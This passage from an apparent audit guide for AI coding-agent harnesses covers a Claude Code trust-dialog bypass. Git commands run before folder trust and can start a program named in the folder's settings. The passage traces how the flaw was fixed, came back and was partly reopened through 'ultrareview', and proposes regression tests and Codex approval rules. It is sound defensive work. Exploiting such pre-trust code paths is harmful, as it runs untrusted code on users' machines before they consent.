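A vendor may also fix a flaw without announcing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another flaw that Manifold found, in Cursor's command-line agent. Cursor fixed it within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. Users had no particular reason to update until Manifold published its own account. The auditor should ask for a public advisory as well as a fix, and shouldn't treat a lack of advisories as evidence that a harness has had few flaws.

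### A flaw that came back

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a trust dialog when an interactive session starts in a folder the user hasn't trusted. The dialog would have little value if code from the folder could run first. One of the GitSpawn flaws was this problem, which Anthropic had fixed before.

| Claude Code version | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0.34 | 5 November 2025 | Anthropic stopped running `git status` before the trust dialog |
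| 2.0.50 | Not given | Five other Git commands still ran before the dialog, and one could start a program that the folder's settings named |
| 2.0.71 | By 16 December 2025 | Anthropic fixed the remaining path |
| 2.1.193 | 25 June 2026 | Manifold found the original start-up behaviour again |
| 2.1.196 | Late June 2026 | Anthropic fixed it again |
| 2.1.252 | Tested on 1 September 2026 | A second path, through the cloud review command `ultrareview`, was still open |

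The 2025 entries follow *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* by Nizry, the Sonar researcher who first discovered the flaw, and the release date comes from The Hacker News. About six months passed between the repair and the version in which Manifold found the flaw again. Nizry did not publish until April 2026, and paddo's summary gives that month as the date of discovery, which would make the flaw seem to have returned within two months.

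A regression test should cover the property and not just the reported example. Anthropic's first repair stopped the command in Nizry's report, but related commands kept running, so a test that looked only for `git status` would have passed on version 2.0.50.

None of these accounts identifies the change that brought the flaw back. paddo offers a plausible explanation for the second path. Anthropic's later repair overrides dangerous Git settings wherever Claude Code calls Git, so each new feature that calls Git needs the same override. Anthropic added `ultrareview` after the 2025 repair, and its code apparently didn't override the relevant setting. Microsoft's VS Code editor had solved the same problem in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user trusted the folder.

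grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports that versions from 2.1.263 onwards contain text for overriding the setting behind the original flaw, and concludes that Claude Code now does so on every Git call. Text inside a program doesn't show that every call uses it. The second path also depended on a different setting, so this evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic has closed it. grith, which sells a security product for agents, did run one useful test. A Git safety option from 2022 that people often recommend did not stop the original flaw, while overriding the setting did. A developer who adopted the recommended option without testing it would have believed the problem solved.

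A better test would check for any use of Git before the user trusts the folder. The auditor puts a stand-in program called `git` first on the search path and has it record every call. The auditor starts the harness in an untrusted folder and leaves the trust dialog unanswered. The test passes if the record is empty. As a control, the auditor accepts the dialog and checks that calls appear, because a harness that uses a built-in Git library would never call the stand-in. The test should take its list of start commands from the program itself, so that a new command such as `ultrareview` is included automatically.

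paddo checked Claude Code's release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog, so reading them would not have been enough.

### When to repeat the audit

Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.193 on 25 June to 2.1.259 by 4 September, nearly one release a day. Nobody can repeat a full audit that often, so it is more practical to run the regression tests on every release and repeat parts of the reading when the relevant code changes.

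Barbaste and colleagues, who compared the April and July 2026 source code of eight harnesses, found several changes that could make an earlier audit misleading:

| Change by July 2026 | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Codex can import settings and sessions from Claude Code | Whether the importer includes permission rules, and whether they have the same effect in Codex |
| OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as its backend | Which harness's gate examines each tool call |
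| OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugin format | Whether a plugin's hooks run at the same points and can still block a call |
| Vendors moved some instructions about the model's behaviour from prompts into configuration | Who can change the configuration, and whether a change requires a new release |

The first change matters because the two harnesses resolve conflicting rules differently. The OpenHands backends could invalidate a whole call-site table, because the functions that carry out actions may now be in another program.

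For each new release, the auditor compares the source with the pinned commit, repeats the text search from the preparation stage and adds every new result to the call-site table. If a gate, the tool registry, the settings loader or the cancellation code has changed, the auditor rereads that part. The auditor also traces each new entry point, scans the new dependency versions for known flaws and updates the pinned commit in each verdict that still holds.

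An audit may need repeating even without a new release. If a company switches operating systems, installs a plugin or turns on automatic approval, the audited configuration no longer matches the one in use. A new model doesn't change what the harness's code permits, but auditors need new runs to measure how often the agent attempts something. An advisory for a competing product is also a good reason to test. The Git problem, for example, had affected VS Code and the JetBrains editors years before it appeared in coding agents.

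### Rules that contain their own tests

The examples of matching and non-matching commands in a Codex rule act as built-in regression tests. This rule makes Codex ask the user before it runs `git push` outside the sandbox:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git pull origin main"],
)
```

If somebody later shortens the pattern to `["git"]`, the rule also matches `git pull`, so the second example fails when Codex loads the file. If somebody narrows the pattern to a different branch, the first example fails. The examples record the author's intention next to the rule, and nobody has to remember to run a separate test.

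The examples test only the pattern, so if somebody changes `decision` from "prompt" to "allow", both examples still pass and Codex no longer asks for approval. The auditor should also find out what Codex does when an example fails. If Codex reports the error and continues without the rest of the file, one outdated example could disable several prohibitions.

A test with a scripted model can cover the rest. The model requests `git push`, and the test, which replaces Git with a harmless program, checks that the program doesn't run until a simulated user approves. The maintainers can add this test and the regression test from every accepted finding to the tests that must pass before each release.
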